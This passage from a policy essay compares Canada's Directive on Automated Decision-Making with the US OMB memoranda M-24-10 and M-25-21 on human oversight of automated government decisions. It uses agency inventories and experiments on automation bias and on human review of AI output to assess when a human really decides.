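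### The small difference between Levels III and IV

Levels III and IV have the same rule on human decisions, which is surprising because the directive describes Level IV decisions as often having irreversible effects. The levels differ mainly in the approval they require, though Level IV also requires a second expert reviewer and somewhat stricter training.

There is a case for putting the extra protection in the Treasury Board's approval. If the department can offer each claimant at most one human decision, the remaining question is whether the system should run at all, and ministers on the Board can answer for that in Parliament. They may also refuse a project that a deputy head under pressure from a backlog would have allowed.

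But the Treasury Board approves the system only once and does not see the claims. If a mistake cannot be undone, it would make sense to ask more of the people handling the case. A second officer could decide independently, or the department could send the claimant a provisional refusal and wait for a reply before making it final. A provisional refusal seems better for catching factual errors, because the claimant knows things that neither officer does. Both take time, but the delay is presumably easiest to justify at Level IV.

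In practice, the four levels work almost like two tiers for human involvement, and the 2024 draft would have moved them further in that direction. It gave Levels I and II the same approver and almost the same training, and it removed most of the training difference between Levels III and IV.

### How much work makes a decision a human's?

Neither the 2023 text nor the 2024 draft defines an intervention point or a final human decision. Both require a person to make the decision, but not to read the file, form a view before seeing the recommendation or write reasons. In the staffing example, if officers spent one minute instead of 15 on each of the 40,000 claims, they would need about 670 hours, less than half of one officer's year, and the department could still argue that a human made every final decision.

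The undefined term therefore lets a Level III department recover most of the savings it would have had at Level II. This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. A manager sets a daily target, officers meet it by trusting the software, and the records show a human decision in every case.

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), is more concrete. Its *Meaningful human involvement* describes a recruiter who uses a tool that scores job candidates. The recruiter goes through all the scores and profiles, including the candidates' responses, weighs the tool's recommendations, can consult further material such as CVs, and then decides on each person. The ICO counts this as meaningful human involvement and requires it for every candidate, not only those with high scores.

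The example comes from a different legal system and concerns a different question, whether UK rules on automated decisions apply at all. It still shows that Canada's text doesn't describe the work the human decision-maker must do. An officer who has seen only the software's summary would have done much less than the recruiter, and a department could establish that from its access logs. Canada's rule already meets the ICO's point about low scorers, because it covers every claimant at Level III.

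The draft's standard of accuracy and appropriateness would have supplied part of one, but it defined the officer's job as reviewing what the system produced. An officer who starts with a recommendation and looks for faults may reach a different result from one who starts with the medical reports, especially if people tend to defer to machines. A rule could require officers to record a provisional view before seeing the recommendation, at least in a sample of cases. That would slow them down, and it would be pointless where the software only organises the file.

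### The case for a fixed rule

Despite these gaps, a fixed rule has advantages over leaving human involvement to each department's judgment. A department can budget for officers before it buys the software, and a supplier knows that its product needs a screen where a person makes the decision. An auditor can show a clear breach if the system issued refusals by itself.

The rule also makes a particular person answerable for the decision. The officer who made it can explain it to an appeal body, and the claimant can ask what that officer considered. This works only if the officer had the time and information to decide differently. Otherwise, the department can truthfully tell the claimant that a human decided, while the officer takes the blame for faults in software that somebody else bought.

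Lawful delegation is another reason to require a final human decision, though a less convincing reason to draw the line at Level III. A statute that gives a power to an official may not allow that official to hand the decision to software, and a final human decision reduces the risk that a court will find that nobody with authority decided. But this legal problem does not depend on impact. A Level II result on the AIA does not give software the legal power to refuse even a minor permit, which is probably why the directive requires departments to consult their lawyers from the concept stage at every level.

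AIGS Canada, a non-profit that works on AI governance and safety, wanted the review to go further. Its *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025) summarises a submission that called for stronger human oversight, continuous monitoring, scenario planning and mandatory safety cases for advanced AI in federal institutions. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. AIGS Canada wanted safeguards comparable to those in nuclear power and aviation.

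The comparison fits poorly for software that sorts permit applications, and a full safety case for every Level II system would cost more than many of those systems save. It fits Level IV much better. There, the department would have to produce evidence before launch that its officers notice the software's mistakes, which the fixed rule lets it assume. For example, it could give officers files with known errors and count how many they catch.

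## When US federal rules require a human to act

Canada's directive grades systems by impact, while the American memoranda only separate uses of AI that need extra safeguards from those that don't. An agency must apply the minimum practices, one of which concerns human oversight, to any use that needs the safeguards. For other uses, the current memorandum does not require anyone to look at individual cases.

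### From two categories to one

In March 2024, OMB issued M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), which defined two kinds of AI that needed extra safeguards. AI was rights-impacting if its output served as a principal basis for a decision or action about a specific person or organisation that had a legal, material, binding or similarly significant effect on their civil rights, equal opportunities or access to critical government services. It was safety-impacting if its output produced an action, or served as a principal basis for a decision, that could significantly affect the safety of people, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets.

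The disability software would have been rights-impacting if its recommendation was a principal basis for refusing the claim. Software that opens the gates of a dam would have been safety-impacting even if nobody made a decision, because it was enough for that category that the output produced an action. Most of the minimum practices applied to both kinds, but only people affected by rights-impacting AI had to receive notice of an adverse decision, human reconsideration and a way to opt out.

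Vought merged the two categories in M-25-21. AI is now high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The definition covers effects on civil rights and privacy, access to programmes such as housing and credit, critical government services, health, infrastructure, and sensitive government assets. The same minimum practices apply to all high-impact AI.

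Both memoranda exclude software that only follows rules written by people. They are therefore narrower than the Canadian directive, which can cover such software if its rules stand in for an expert's judgment. If a US agency refused disability claims using software with 400 rules drafted by its own doctors, neither memorandum would apply, although a mistaken refusal would hurt the claimant as much as one from software the memoranda cover.

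Both memoranda list purposes for which AI is presumed to need the safeguards. M-24-10 had 14 entries for safety and 14 for rights, with some overlap. M-25-21 has 15, including medical diagnosis, risk assessments of people seeking to enter the country, federal hiring, and most of what a benefits agency might automate: deciding claims, checking continued eligibility, detecting fraud and setting penalties. The newer list leaves out several earlier entries, such as protecting the integrity of elections, detecting emotions, monitoring students and recommending who should have custody of a child. AI used for the omitted purposes can still meet the general definition, but an agency that decides it doesn't no longer has to rebut a presumption.

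The wording of the presumption also changed. Under M-24-10, it arose when an agency used AI to "control or significantly influence" the outcome of a listed activity. Under M-25-21, it arises when a listed use of AI serves as a principal basis for a decision or action. Read literally, the new wording is almost circular, because an agency would have to find that the output is a principal basis before it could presume that the system is high-impact. But agencies generally seem to treat a listed purpose as enough to raise the presumption, then ask whether the output is a principal basis.

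### The principal-basis test

Neither memorandum defines "a principal basis", but the word "a" means that an output can qualify even if the officer had other reasons for a refusal. M-25-21 states that a use can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision, so an officer's signature alone does not take a use out of the category. A footnote adds that AI used in a high-impact process is not itself high-impact if its output is not a principal basis for the decision. An agency therefore has to judge how much the output contributes to the decision.

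The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which is responsible for federal hiring policy, has published the most detailed official reading of the high-impact standard. OPM's *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee* explains that agencies had been too cautious in interpreting it. OPM's director, Kupor (2026), responded with guidance on common uses of AI in recruitment, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*. Kupor's test depends on what actually justifies the decision. If an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result, the AI output is generally not a principal basis, because the official's own work justifies the decision.

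For résumé screening, this means the official reviews the applicant's whole package as well as the AI's summary, justifies the result from the source documents, and should be able to reach the same result from those documents alone. The AI's output has to identify the documents it relies on, and the agency has to check the output's accuracy by sampling, especially for decisions that would remove an applicant.

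Under the guidance, review does not count if officials in practice approve the AI's output without looking at the underlying record. The agency must then treat the use as high-impact, whatever its procedures call for. The same applies if an official rejects an applicant for reasons that only restate the AI's. An AI-generated score is likely to be a principal basis for the decision if the certifying official cannot trace it to the adopted criteria and the applicant's own answers. However, Kupor lets officials review how a score was derived "in summary form", which could be much less demanding than reading the file.

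OPM developed this view on hiring in consultation with OMB, but it is not an official OMB determination. Its reasoning also applies fairly easily to benefits. If an officer spends a minute on the disability claim and accepts the recommended refusal, the software supplied the justification and the use is high-impact. If the officer reads the medical reports, applies the eligibility rules and records why the claimant does not meet them, the agency has a good argument that the use is not high-impact.

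The American test is almost the reverse of the Canadian one. In Canada, a high impact level obliges the department to have a human decide, whereas under Kupor's reading, having a human who really decides can exempt the agency from the high-impact safeguards. An agency with careful officers may not have to test its software, monitor it or offer an appeal under M-25-21, while an agency whose officers sign whatever they receive has to do all three.

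This makes some sense. If officers would reach the same results without the software, its mistakes should do less damage, and an agency shouldn't have to spend months testing a tool that only finds the right page in a file. But testing and monitoring also catch problems that a careful officer cannot. Someone who reads one claim at a time can't see that the software gives lower scores to people with a particular illness. M-25-21 recognises that risks can arise when AI "merely informs" a decision, and when the people involved do not know how much it influenced them, but it doesn't require the minimum practices in those cases.

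This problem also arises in the EU, because the AI Act has its own test for exempting systems from a high-risk category.

### How agencies have used the test

FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’* reports that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) listed nearly 450 uses of AI in its 2025 inventory and classified two as high-impact. HHS presumed another 13 to be high-impact but determined that they were not. The high-impact share was 23% at Homeland Security, 36% at Justice and 59% at Veterans Affairs.

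One of the 13 systems extracts information about the parents of children separated from their families at the border. HHS classified it as safety-impacting in 2024. In 2025, HHS reasoned that the system only extracts key data from notices and that its outputs are not a principal basis for any significant decision. This is plausible, because a tool that flags a missing detail can prompt staff to ask for it. But extraction can matter a lot if staff stop reading the original notices, and the inventory entry doesn't give enough detail to tell whether they still read them.

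Another HHS system handles reports about the safety of children released from the department's care. A similar entry from 2024 covered software that would also recommend which reports to deal with first, but the 2025 entry does not mention prioritisation. The order in which staff read the reports could determine how long a child stays in danger, so the lower classification makes sense if HHS dropped that function. A third planned system would do the first scoring of nursing scholarship essays, and HHS did not even list it as presumed high-impact.

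Homeland Security relied on similar reasoning. According to FedScoop's coverage of the department's January 2026 inventory, it explained most of its removals from the category by describing the AI as supportive. This explanation is weak on its own, because a recommendation to refuse a claim is also supportive. The classification should depend on whether the officer has an independent reason to refuse.

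Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights non-profit, made much the same objection to OPM's guidance. In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), he welcomed the clearer instructions but objected that software could summarise and assess candidates, and recommend what to do with them, without meeting the minimum practices. Kupor's conditions partly answer this objection, since the safeguards apply again when an official only follows the recommendation. The remaining worry is that agencies judge for themselves whether they meet those conditions.

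Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, would prefer to ask whether AI is part of a decision-making process. She told FedScoop that this is much easier to establish than whether AI is a principal basis for the decision (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). Canada's directive comes close to this test, since it covers systems that merely assist an officer. But an agency using the test would have to apply the safeguards to many trivial tools, unless it also graded the tools by impact, as Canada does.

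### The paperwork for leaving

An agency that rebuts the presumption must document its reasons, but the procedure is now simpler. Under M-24-10, only the agency's chief AI officer could make the determination, after a documented risk assessment specific to the system and its context. The officer could not delegate the determination and had to report it to OMB within 30 days. Under M-25-21, an "appropriate agency official" makes the determination and notifies the chief AI officer in writing. The agency reports the determination to OMB only on request.

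The chief AI officer can still reopen any determination, and the agency must publish a summary with its justification. These safeguards are useful if the summaries contain enough detail. Anex-Ries complained that some of HHS's justifications were only two sentences long. Under Kupor's model text for hiring, an agency would give more detail, including the facts of the workflow that show why the output is not a principal basis. The agency would also commit to revisiting the determination if audits show that the human review does not work as documented. An agency that used this text for its benefit software would at least have to state what its officers are supposed to do.

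### Pilots and waivers

M-25-21 also lets an agency pilot high-impact AI on real cases without meeting all the minimum practices, provided the pilot is limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer has certified it. The agency must let people opt in and out when possible, with enough notice to make an informed choice, and must apply the minimum practices where practicable. The memorandum sets no maximum number of people or months. A benefits agency could therefore describe a trial on 2,000 claims as limited, and some of those claimants could be refused benefits.

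M-24-10 had no equivalent exemption. It excluded AI that an agency used solely to evaluate a product before buying it or to carry out the required tests, but this exclusion covered real-world use only where the memorandum specifically allowed it. Canada's directive also covers a pilot as soon as its outputs contribute to decisions about real clients. The American exemption makes it easier to find problems before a national launch, but the people in the trial bear more of the risk.

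The chief AI officer can waive one or more minimum practices for a particular system after a written risk assessment. The officer must find either that the practice would reduce the overall protection of people's safety or rights, or that it would unacceptably obstruct the agency's critical work. In principle, the officer could waive the practice on human oversight. An agency with a large backlog might argue that having staff review each claim would stop payments, which would also harm claimants.

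The chief AI officer cannot delegate the power to grant waivers, must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and must certify every year that each one is still valid. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* required agencies to publish summaries of their waivers by 3 April 2026. For uses it keeps secret, an agency must still publish how many have waivers and how many practices it has waived for each. But the officer is also responsible for promoting AI in the agency, so the arrangement depends a good deal on that person's willingness to refuse waivers that colleagues want.

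Agency policies can add their own waiver powers. In October 2026, FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* reported that the department's chief AI officer could now waive any requirement in its AI directive, including its list of prohibited uses. Experts criticised the provision. A departmental policy does not override M-25-21, so the OMB conditions for waiving a minimum practice should still apply, but the department can presumably relax its own prohibitions as it likes.

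### What M-24-10 required of people, and when

M-24-10 required agencies to examine their rights-impacting and safety-impacting systems and identify any decisions or actions that the AI could not take without additional human oversight, intervention and accountability. OMB did not tell agencies which decisions or actions to include. A benefits agency could have let software approve claims but required an officer to refuse them. It could also have let software refuse claims with missing forms, but not claims that depended on medical evidence. Because the memo said "any decisions", an agency could even have concluded that no decision needed additional oversight.

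Where immediate human intervention was impracticable, M-24-10 required the agency to provide a fail-safe that minimised the risk of significant harm. The memorandum's example is a safety mechanism that must act at once to prevent harm. Software that closes a gas valve when it detects a leak is one such mechanism. If an operator had to approve the closure, the gas might ignite first. The memorandum therefore did not require a human to approve the activation, but the agency still had to decide how people would oversee the mechanism and be accountable for it. Engineers could test the valve and set its threshold beforehand, then investigate each closure and decide when to reopen the valve.

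Unlike the valve, which has to act before a person can, a benefit refusal can wait for an officer without anyone coming to sudden harm. Delay still matters to a claimant with no income, but the agency could deal with that by letting the software approve clear cases or by making an interim payment. But "impracticable" is a flexible word, and an agency with too few officers might have tried to apply it to an ordinary backlog. A good fail-safe for existing claimants would then have been to keep paying the benefit until an officer could look at the case.

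M-24-10 also gave affected people ways to bring a human into the process, including through notice. When the use of AI led to an adverse decision about someone, such as a denial of benefits, the agency had to tell them, provide a way to contact it and, where applicable, explain their right to appeal. Agencies also had a more general duty to give reasonable and timely notice to people whom a service's AI was likely to affect. According to a footnote, this notice should come before the AI took a significant action, wherever feasible. The agency could delay the notice during a criminal investigation.

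People could then seek human consideration and a possible remedy through the memorandum's "fallback and escalation system". Agencies could use an existing appeals process, but if the law or practical obstacles prevented an appeal, they had to create another mechanism for human oversight. Phrases such as "where practicable" and "if appropriate" qualified the duty, but the requirement for an alternative limited how much an agency could rely on them.

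The opt-out was the only one of these rights that could put a human in charge before the decision. Where practicable, agencies had to let people choose a human alternative to the AI and make that option prominent and easy to use. The memorandum described this as especially important where people reasonably expected an alternative or where not having one would restrict access to a service. The disability claimant might have opted out if her illness was rare and she doubted that software would assess it correctly.

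The opt-out requirement had considerable exceptions. Agencies did not have to offer an opt-out from AI used solely for preventing, detecting or investigating fraud, for cybersecurity incidents or for criminal investigations. The chief AI officer could also waive the requirement if the human alternative would be less fair or would impose undue hardship on the agency. An opt-out also helps only people who know enough to want one. Still, it let claimants choose when a human became involved, which no other provision in either memorandum does outside a pilot.

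### What M-25-21 kept and dropped

M-25-21 requires agencies to ensure human oversight, intervention and accountability "suitable for high-impact use cases". This is more direct than M-24-10 in one respect, because every high-impact use must have suitable oversight, whereas under M-24-10 an agency could find that no decision needed more oversight. But agencies no longer have to list the decisions their software may not make alone. Without such a list to compare with the system's logs, an auditor has very little basis for judging whether oversight is "suitable".

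A fail-safe used to be compulsory where a person could not intervene in time. Now agencies must have one whether or not a person can intervene, but only "when practicable and consistent with existing agency practices". The memorandum keeps the example of the automatic safety mechanism but drops the sentence about impracticable human intervention that the example originally illustrated. An agency whose existing practices include no fail-safe could argue that it does not need one, which is odd for systems where no human can act in time.

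| Duty | M-24-10 | M-25-21 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | Identify decisions the AI may not take without additional oversight | Provide oversight suitable for the use | Kept, but less specific |
| Fail-safe | Required if immediate human intervention is impracticable | Required when practicable and consistent with existing practices | Weakened |
| Human review and appeal | Timely human consideration where practicable, or another form of oversight if no appeal is possible | Timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate | Kept, without the alternative |
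| Notice of an adverse decision | Required for rights-impacting AI | No general duty | Dropped |
| Opt-out | Required for rights-impacting AI, with exceptions | Only in pilots, when possible | Dropped for normal use |
| Operator training | Periodic, including on automation bias | Periodic, with no mention of automation bias | Kept, but less specific |
| Human review of the system's performance | At least once a year, and after significant changes | Periodic, where feasible | Weakened |

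M-24-10 required human review and appeal only for rights-impacting AI. M-25-21 extends this protection to all high-impact AI, including systems that mainly affect safety. Someone injured by an automated vehicle might benefit from this change, though an appeal cannot undo the injury.

Neither memorandum sets a general rule that a human must make the final decision. An agency can have an officer review a refusal before it is issued, have staff monitor batches of results, or rely mainly on appeals, as long as it can defend its choice as suitable. The memoranda leave in place any other laws that require an official to decide. But M-25-21 itself would allow software to make the final decision on a claim that would need a final human decision at Canada's Level III.

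The memorandum's duty to provide human review after a decision is firmer than its duty to provide human oversight beforehand. It specifies that people affected by AI-enabled decisions should get human review and a chance to appeal, and roughly how quickly, but gives no comparable details for oversight. The words "when appropriate" weaken the review duty, and so does the loss of the notice requirement, because a claimant who does not know that software assessed her medical reports may not think to challenge the assessment. The benefit scheme may still entitle her to a refusal letter and an appeal, in which case her protection comes mainly from that scheme.

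The 2025 memorandum still retained a significant number of the earlier risk management practices, Anex-Ries told FedScoop for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. He took this as a sign of broad political support for them. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Agencies kept 175 of the previously covered uses, about 85%, in the new high-impact category. They downgraded 32, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, and labeled eight others high-impact for the first time.

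In more than half of the 32 downgrades, the agency's reason was that the AI was not a principal basis. Valerie Wirtschafter, who analysed the inventories for Brookings, considers that definition extremely narrow. But the principal-basis test was already in M-24-10, so the 2025 memorandum is not solely responsible for it. The main changes were to the wording of the presumption and who could rebut it. I think there is a strong case that the rules on testing, training and impact assessments carried over, but a much weaker one for the individual claimant's protections. She has lost her notice and her opt-out, which she could have used without waiting for the agency to notice a problem.

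### Compliance before the new deadline

Agencies had already struggled with the older rules in M-24-10, which gave them until 1 December 2024 to apply its minimum practices. They could ask OMB for one extension of up to a year for each use. The government's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* reports that, as of 16 December 2024, agencies had identified 227 rights-impacting or safety-impacting uses, and 206 such uses had received extensions. If both figures cover the same set of systems, about nine in ten did not fully comply on time. Agencies most often needed more time for practices such as independent evaluations, impact assessments and measures against emerging risks.

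An agency with an extension could still have done some of the required work. *AI in Action*, a page on the federal chief information officers' website, reported that agencies had completed impact assessments for more than 80% of covered uses and independent evaluations for more than 70%. Progress on individual rights was slower. Nearly half of the rights-impacting uses had a process for appealing, opting out or both.

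Vought's memorandum then moved the deadline to 3 April 2026 and included no procedure for extensions. Agencies that had worked on their safeguards since March 2024 therefore had about two years in total. Agencies were supposed to publish their compliance plans by 30 September 2025, but FedScoop could find only about 20. The agencies that published them had made varying progress with their high-impact systems.

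The consolidated inventory for 2025 contained about 3,600 uses. Brookings counted 445 high-impact uses (12.3%), up about a quarter from the 351 covered uses (16.5%) in the final 2024 inventory. Much of the inventory's growth came from changes such as NASA's decision to report research projects it had previously left out, so the lower share does not establish that agencies hid risky systems. Agencies placed another 110 uses in a new category for those presumed high-impact but determined not to be, about one for every four that remained high-impact.

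Brookings also found that more than 85% of the deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about risk management. Where a field was empty, outsiders could not confirm that the safeguard existed, although it may have. Many of the entries also predated the April deadline.

### What happened in April 2026

FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done to meet the deadline and compared some of the answers with their inventories.

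| Agency | High-impact uses | Position around the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 90 deployed | All compliance fields filled in; four uses retired or moved back to pre-deployment |
| Labor | 1 | Reported no active non-compliant uses; others paused or discontinued |
| NASA | 1 | Monitoring protocols unfinished and independent review not completed |
| State | 3 | One retired after a pilot; no information on an appeal process for the other two |
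| Environmental Protection Agency | 1 deployed | Not all requirements met; another system reclassified as not high-impact |
| Energy | 2 deployed, before reclassification | Both reclassified as not high-impact |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce, Transportation | Not updated | No updated inventory published and no reply to FedScoop |

Veterans Affairs had by far the largest task among the agencies that reported progress. Its systems include tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. It withdrew four systems, so the deadline had some effect, although any moved back to pre-deployment could return once the agency completes the paperwork. NASA's case is a reason to check official assurances against the inventory. A spokesperson had told FedScoop that the agency's one high-impact use had the proper guardrails.

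Agencies could also meet the deadline by reclassifying systems, which was not always suspicious. The Department of Energy downgraded two entries at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, including one for Microsoft's Copilot assistant. A general office assistant seems unlikely to be a principal basis for many decisions about people's rights, unless staff used it for a purpose that deserved its own entry. The Department of Homeland Security's later changes are harder to assess. FedScoop reported that the department removed the high-impact label from a mobile identity system for travellers in its updated inventory without giving a justification.

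Agencies made almost no use of waivers. The Department of Energy was one of the only agencies with one. It had waived the independent review for a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that finds lessons learned in past documents, even though it classified the tool as not high-impact and so apparently did not need a waiver. Anex-Ries expected waivers to become more common. For now, an agency that finds the minimum practices inconvenient can avoid them more easily with a principal-basis determination, which removes all of them at once and does not have to meet the conditions for a waiver.

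No good count exists of the systems that agencies stopped using because they failed the minimum practices. Agencies retired about 9% of all uses in the 2025 inventory, but this includes low-risk systems and projects that ended for ordinary reasons. The rule to discontinue non-compliant AI seems to have had limited effect at Homeland Security. Its Mobile Fortify app lets officers photograph someone and look for a biometric match in a database. The department listed the app as high-impact and had deployed it by January 2026 with several minimum practices incomplete. It published no update by the April deadline. Darrell West of Brookings said the partial government shutdown was no excuse, since agencies had known the date for a year.

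The inventories are also a poor guide to when humans act. OMB's reporting guidance contains nine risk management fields for deployed high-impact systems, including whether there is a fail-safe, an appeal process and training for operators. None covers whether a person decides each case or when someone intervenes. An agency could fill in every field without disclosing whether an officer reads a disability claim before the refusal goes out. Adding one question on this would add little work for agencies, and it would let researchers compare how agencies use the discretion that the word "suitable" gives them.

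No later OMB memorandum appears to have changed these duties. A 2026 memorandum on commercial products concerns purchasing, and Kupor's guidance of 27 August 2026 treats M-25-21 as the controlling text. Staff cuts may change agencies' practice before OMB changes the rule. In October 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reported that an IT official at the Department of Agriculture no longer considered it sustainable to keep a human in the loop with a reduced workforce. Under a fixed rule like Canada's, such a department would have to find more officers, obtain an exception or stop using the system. Under M-25-21, it could also decide that later and lighter oversight is suitable, and rely more on affected people to catch errors by appealing.

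## Checking that the human really decides

Canada's requirement for a final human decision and the American principal-basis test both depend on an official who does more than sign the decision. Both can fail to protect the disability claimant if automation bias keeps that official from noticing the software's mistakes.

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. An officer makes an omission error by failing to act because the software raised no alert, for example by not asking for a specialist's letter that is missing from the file. An officer makes a commission error by following wrong advice despite evidence against it, for example by refusing the claim even though the letter is in the file and contradicts the recommendation. People also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, when they reject advice that is better than their own judgment.

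### Green's argument

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) covers 41 policy documents, including statutes, official guidance and the manuals of American risk-assessment tools. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by automated means, 14, including Canada's directive, emphasise human discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgment at the moment the algorithm produces its output in a case, so his criticism applies to the final human decision but not to expert review of a system before launch.

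His first objection is that people can't reliably do what these policies ask of them. Automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to check the machine. London police judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges depart from risk scores, but often to detain people whom the tool recommended releasing, and they treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Spotting the software's bad predictions is also harder than it looks, because agencies usually buy software for predicting better than the staff who must check it.

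The second objection follows from the first. If a government accepts doubtful software because a person will check it, and that person can't, the oversight rule has helped put a bad system into use. The rule also shifts blame from the people who chose the system to the people who use it. After Detroit police arrested a man on a wrong facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work. The investigators had been careless, but the department's leaders had chosen the system, which the chief had admitted was wrong 96% of the time.

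Green's evidence is mixed. He cites an evaluation in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their screening tool's errors. He also accepts that algorithmic advice can make people's predictions more accurate overall, even though they tend to depart from it in the wrong cases. The research therefore supports presuming that oversight will fail unless someone has shown otherwise, which is roughly the rule he proposes.

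Under that proposal, an agency would have to justify a high-stakes algorithm in writing before using it. Some uses would be prohibited. For the others, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If people would work with the algorithm, the agency would need experimental evidence that those people could oversee it and that it improved their decisions. Developers would test it first on laypeople, which is quick and cheap, and then on practitioners in a laboratory setting. The public or a democratically accountable body would have to approve the agency's report before launch, and the agency would keep monitoring how staff used the system afterwards. None of the policies he surveyed required agencies to test people and algorithms together in advance.

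A laboratory can't reproduce a backlog, and officers who know they are in an experiment probably read more carefully. Public approval would also be slow if every small tool needed it, but Green would apply the procedure only above a certain level of stakes. A government that already grades its systems could therefore require it for the upper grades.

### Experiments on people who make the final decision

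*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether professionals would correct discriminatory advice. First, 528 members of the public did sums for five minutes and decided how much of a loan to pay back. The study used the results to train AI models to predict who would perform well. Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each looked at 12 pairs of these applicants online and chose whom to hire or lend to. The professionals earned more if an applicant they had chosen performed well.

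Of these professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 got advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 got advice from a "generic" AI that used both. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants which AI they had and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The warning made no visible difference, as participants were equally likely to follow either AI. Participants who decided alone somewhat favoured women. This preference disappeared among those advised by the fair AI, while those advised by the generic AI discriminated against women and Italian applicants. The discriminatory advice affected the outcome even though a human made every final choice.

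Gaudeul and colleagues nevertheless describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion, because participants followed neither AI closely. Even when the AI gave one applicant a clearly better grade, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice. The two findings are compatible, since advice can influence each choice only weakly and still tilt the overall result. The danger is that participants resisted good and bad advice equally, so their scepticism didn't help them separate the two.

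Participants in these experiments were paid around five euros to choose between short online profiles, although the EDPS, the data protection supervisor for the EU's own institutions, calls them field experiments. A benefits officer, by contrast, has a file, legal criteria and a real claimant. The follow-up interviews with 13 participants may be more relevant to ordinary office work. The professionals saw themselves as representing their employer, did not want to challenge its guidelines, and wanted more guidance on when to override the AI. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's own summary, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

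Medical experiments test the effect of a single wrong recommendation more directly. The EDPS describes one in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with an AI's suggested classification. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, and even experienced radiologists were affected. In another, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described in short vignettes. They chose less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation. A benefits department that adds a simple explanation to each recommended refusal could therefore make its officers worse at catching mistakes.

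AI can also improve human work. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether court cases met the requirements for a default judgment, which a court can give when the defendant does not respond. With an AI assistant, they were more accurate and took 24% to 34% less time (sample of 204). This is good evidence for giving officers a tool that helps them check a file, but weaker evidence that they would catch the tool's mistakes, because the average accuracy of a person working with AI can rise even if the person misses most of the AI's mistakes.

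### Time pressure

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where errors are costly, sets out the basic constraint on review. If V is the number of cases in a period, L the time a proper review takes and C the reviewers' available time, a department can review every case properly only if

V × L ≤ C.

The department with 40,000 claims a year needs 10,000 officer hours to spend 15 minutes on each claim. If it has only 4,000, officers must average six minutes per claim or leave some undecided.

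If the software is wrong on a share p of V claims and reviewers catch a share d of its errors, V × p × (1 − d) errors get through. With 40,000 claims, a 5% error rate and reviewers who catch 60% of errors, they catch 1,200 and miss 800. The department sees only the 1,200 and may take them as proof that its oversight works.

Evidence from patent offices suggests how a shortage of time affects decisions. Patent examiners decide applications themselves, and they get fewer hours for each one after a promotion. According to *Flow-by-Flow*, promoted examiners search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid. Promotion may also change other things about the job, so this evidence doesn't isolate the effect of time as cleanly as an experiment would. Examiners probably grant more when short of time because they need to find a reason to refuse a patent, which takes work.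 An officer who starts with a recommended refusal needs to find a reason to approve, so the same shortage of time would probably hurt the claimant.

### Experiments on people who check finished work

Someone reviewing completed work has a different task from an officer deciding a claim. Recent experiments on this kind of review mostly involve AI agents, which carry out a series of steps by themselves. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people checking such an agent's work. With the usual display of the agent's steps, they missed small errors that mattered. A new display, which set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but their final accuracy hardly changed.

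*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar result from a controlled study of 36 people overseeing an AI agent that wrote software. The participants were confident but missed defects that caused no visible failure, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a particular fault. A benefits officer would make the same mistake by checking that every box on the form is filled in, but not whether the medical report supports the score.

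These results don't transfer directly to an appeal. Nobody told the reviewers where to look, whereas a claimant who appeals can point out that the software misread her doctor's letter, which should make the error easier to find. But the appeal officer also sees that both the software and another officer have already refused the claim, which could make the refusal seem better founded than it is. None of these experiments measured how the two effects balance, so they don't show whether an appeal officer catches more errors than the officer who first decides.

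### What regulators look for

European and UK law put special limits on decisions made solely by automated means. An organisation can avoid those limits if a person is meaningfully involved, so data protection regulators have had to decide when human involvement is real. Their tests mostly concern the conditions in which reviewers work, which are easier to inspect than the number of errors they catch.

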